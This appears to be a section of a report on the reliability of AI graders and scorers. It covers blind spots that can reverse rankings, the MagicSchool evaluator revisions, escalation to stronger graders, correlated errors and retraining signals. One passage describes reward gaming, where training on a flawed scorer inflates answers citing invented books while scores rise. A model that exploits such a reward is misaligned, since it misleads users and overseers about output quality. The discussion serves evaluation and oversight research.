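The effect of a grader's blind spot depends on how the developer uses the grades. It doesn't change a ranking if it lowers every system's score by the same amount. But systems rarely have the same weaknesses, and a grader weaker than the systems it ranks can even reverse their order.

Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions marked against the grader's answers. Suppose the grader is right on 80 of 100 questions. Systems A and B are also right on those 80, but A is right on 85 in total and B on 95. A shares 15 of the grader's 20 mistakes, so it scores 95, while B shares only 5 and scores 85.

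Adding graders may not help. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered comparison of graders from different providers, found that the majority vote of five graders did no better than the best single grader.

When people review only the outputs that a scorer flags, they can dismiss false alarms but never see the faulty outputs that the scorer missed. The only protection is to have people also check some unflagged outputs, including extra cases of the kinds most likely to cause harm.

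A scorer's blind spot does the most harm when the scorer is used as a training reward, because the effect grows with each round. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers cite an invented book, and the scorer always gives these answers the top score. If the scorer is only used to rank chatbots, these answers can raise the chatbot's pass rate by at most 1 percentage point. Now suppose that in each round of training, the chatbot writes four answers to each question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score and trains the chatbot to write answers like those. If training works perfectly, the share of answers that cite invented books rises to 4% after the first round, then to 15%, 47% and 92% after the next three.

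Training a model on the scorer's grades could raise the average score in every round while the answers get worse, though real training is less regular. A scorer that is good enough for a ranking may therefore be unsafe as a reward. The developer should have people grade samples throughout training, and stop training if the scorer's grades rise but the human grades don't.

### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

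When serious faults are rare, most of a scorer's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 has a serious fault, and a scorer catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 faulty ones and 999 sound ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI graders used at MagicSchool, an American company that makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, the graders reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. A second model re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94% of them.

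The team revised 21 graders, each of which checks for one kind of failure. It chose a model for each grader, rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear or pervasive failures counted, and had many of the graders judge each case up to five times and flag it only if every run found a failure. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

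The company reported these results itself, and the before-and-after comparison is not exact. The team checked the old flags using both fixed rules and human assessment, but checked all the new ones by hand. It also used the same test cases to choose the settings and to report the results. Of the 43 correct flags that remained, 30 were for broken or cut-off answers, which are easier to recognise than bad teaching.

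The team wrote 570 examples of blatant failures to check that serious failures still reached reviewers, and the graders caught all of them. But these examples were also synthetic, and each grader was tested on only 12 to 79 of them. For the grader tested on 12, a perfect result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

The examples also provide little information about borderline failures. If a grader recognises a fault in 80% of runs, five runs will all flag it only 33% of the time. The team records split verdicts separately, at lower priority, and accepts this limitation because the flags are used to guide product changes rather than to protect pupils in real time.

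MagicSchool's graders are large prompted models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, so the figures don't show how well distilled scorers would do. The company considered training open models instead but judged the benefit too uncertain to justify the initial cost.

### Passing uncertain cases to the strong grader

Sending uncertain cases to the strong grader can recover much of the accuracy that a smaller scorer loses, as Huang and colleagues found with JudgeLM. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human-labelled examples to set the confidence thresholds for this method, which guarantees that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the developer chooses. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the system guaranteed over 80% agreement on almost 80% of cases and gave no verdict on the rest, even though it relied partly on small models such as Mistral-7B.

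Recent results are good when the first grader is strong. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Jev, a fast model that returns probabilities instead of text, judged the pairs in LLMBar and passed 10% of them to Claude Opus. The combination was right on 90.7% of the pairs at 15% of the cost of Opus alone, which was right on 91.7%. On RewardBench 2, the threshold for passing cases to Opus failed and sent none. The development set had only 78 items, and the paper concludes that a few hundred labelled items from the real task are necessary.

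Confident errors are harder to fix, because the scorer never passes them on. The strong grader may also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) collects 84 of Jev's most confident errors on criteria such as the quality of an essay or a chatbot's reply. Three prompted language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's.

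Many of these cases were debatable. Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 that several people had rated. Still, combining Jev with one of the three models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The main benefit was cost, which the combination cut by more than half on seven of nine test sets with no loss of accuracy compared with the best language model.

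The overlap in errors can be much smaller. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that GPT-6 shared only 15 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, whose questions have definite right answers. A stronger fallback and clearer questions probably both reduced the overlap.

Passing uncertain answers to a fallback is likely to work less well for a distilled scorer, because the fallback is usually the teacher it learned from. If the teacher wrongly rejects nearly every one-sentence answer, the scorer learns to reject them with high confidence, so they won't be passed on at any confidence threshold. If the teacher wrongly rejects 60% of them, the scorer may be uncertain and pass them to the teacher, which will still reject most of them. The developer should therefore choose a fallback that makes different mistakes, and have people check a random sample of the scorer's confident grades.

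### When to retrain

The clearest sign is a fall in accuracy on these random checks that is larger than chance would explain. If the scorer was right on 88% of 400 outputs in the acceptance test and 85% of another 400 later, the difference could easily be luck, but a fall to 80% is unlikely to be.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A developer who tests for a change every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the developer checks the results.

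Other signs appear before any measurable drop in accuracy. The scorer may pass more cases to the strong grader than it used to, a new model may start producing the outputs, or users may begin asking for something absent from the training data, such as answers in another language. In each case, new human labels are needed first to check the scorer, because it may still be accurate. But a new error type or a new definition of "major" makes the old training labels out of date immediately.

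A sudden change in the pass rate is usually a reason to investigate before retraining. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one grader's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, although the answers had not become worse. A developer who runs a fixed copy of a small scorer avoids such upgrades, so the scorer's grades on an unchanged anchor set should stay the same. A change in those grades suggests a software fault, while a change only in the grades of new outputs suggests that the outputs themselves are different.

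If the checks show that the smaller scorer and its teacher misjudge the same kind of case, more annotations from that teacher will only reinforce the error. The developer then has to correct the labels for such cases by hand or get them from a grader that people have found reliable on them.
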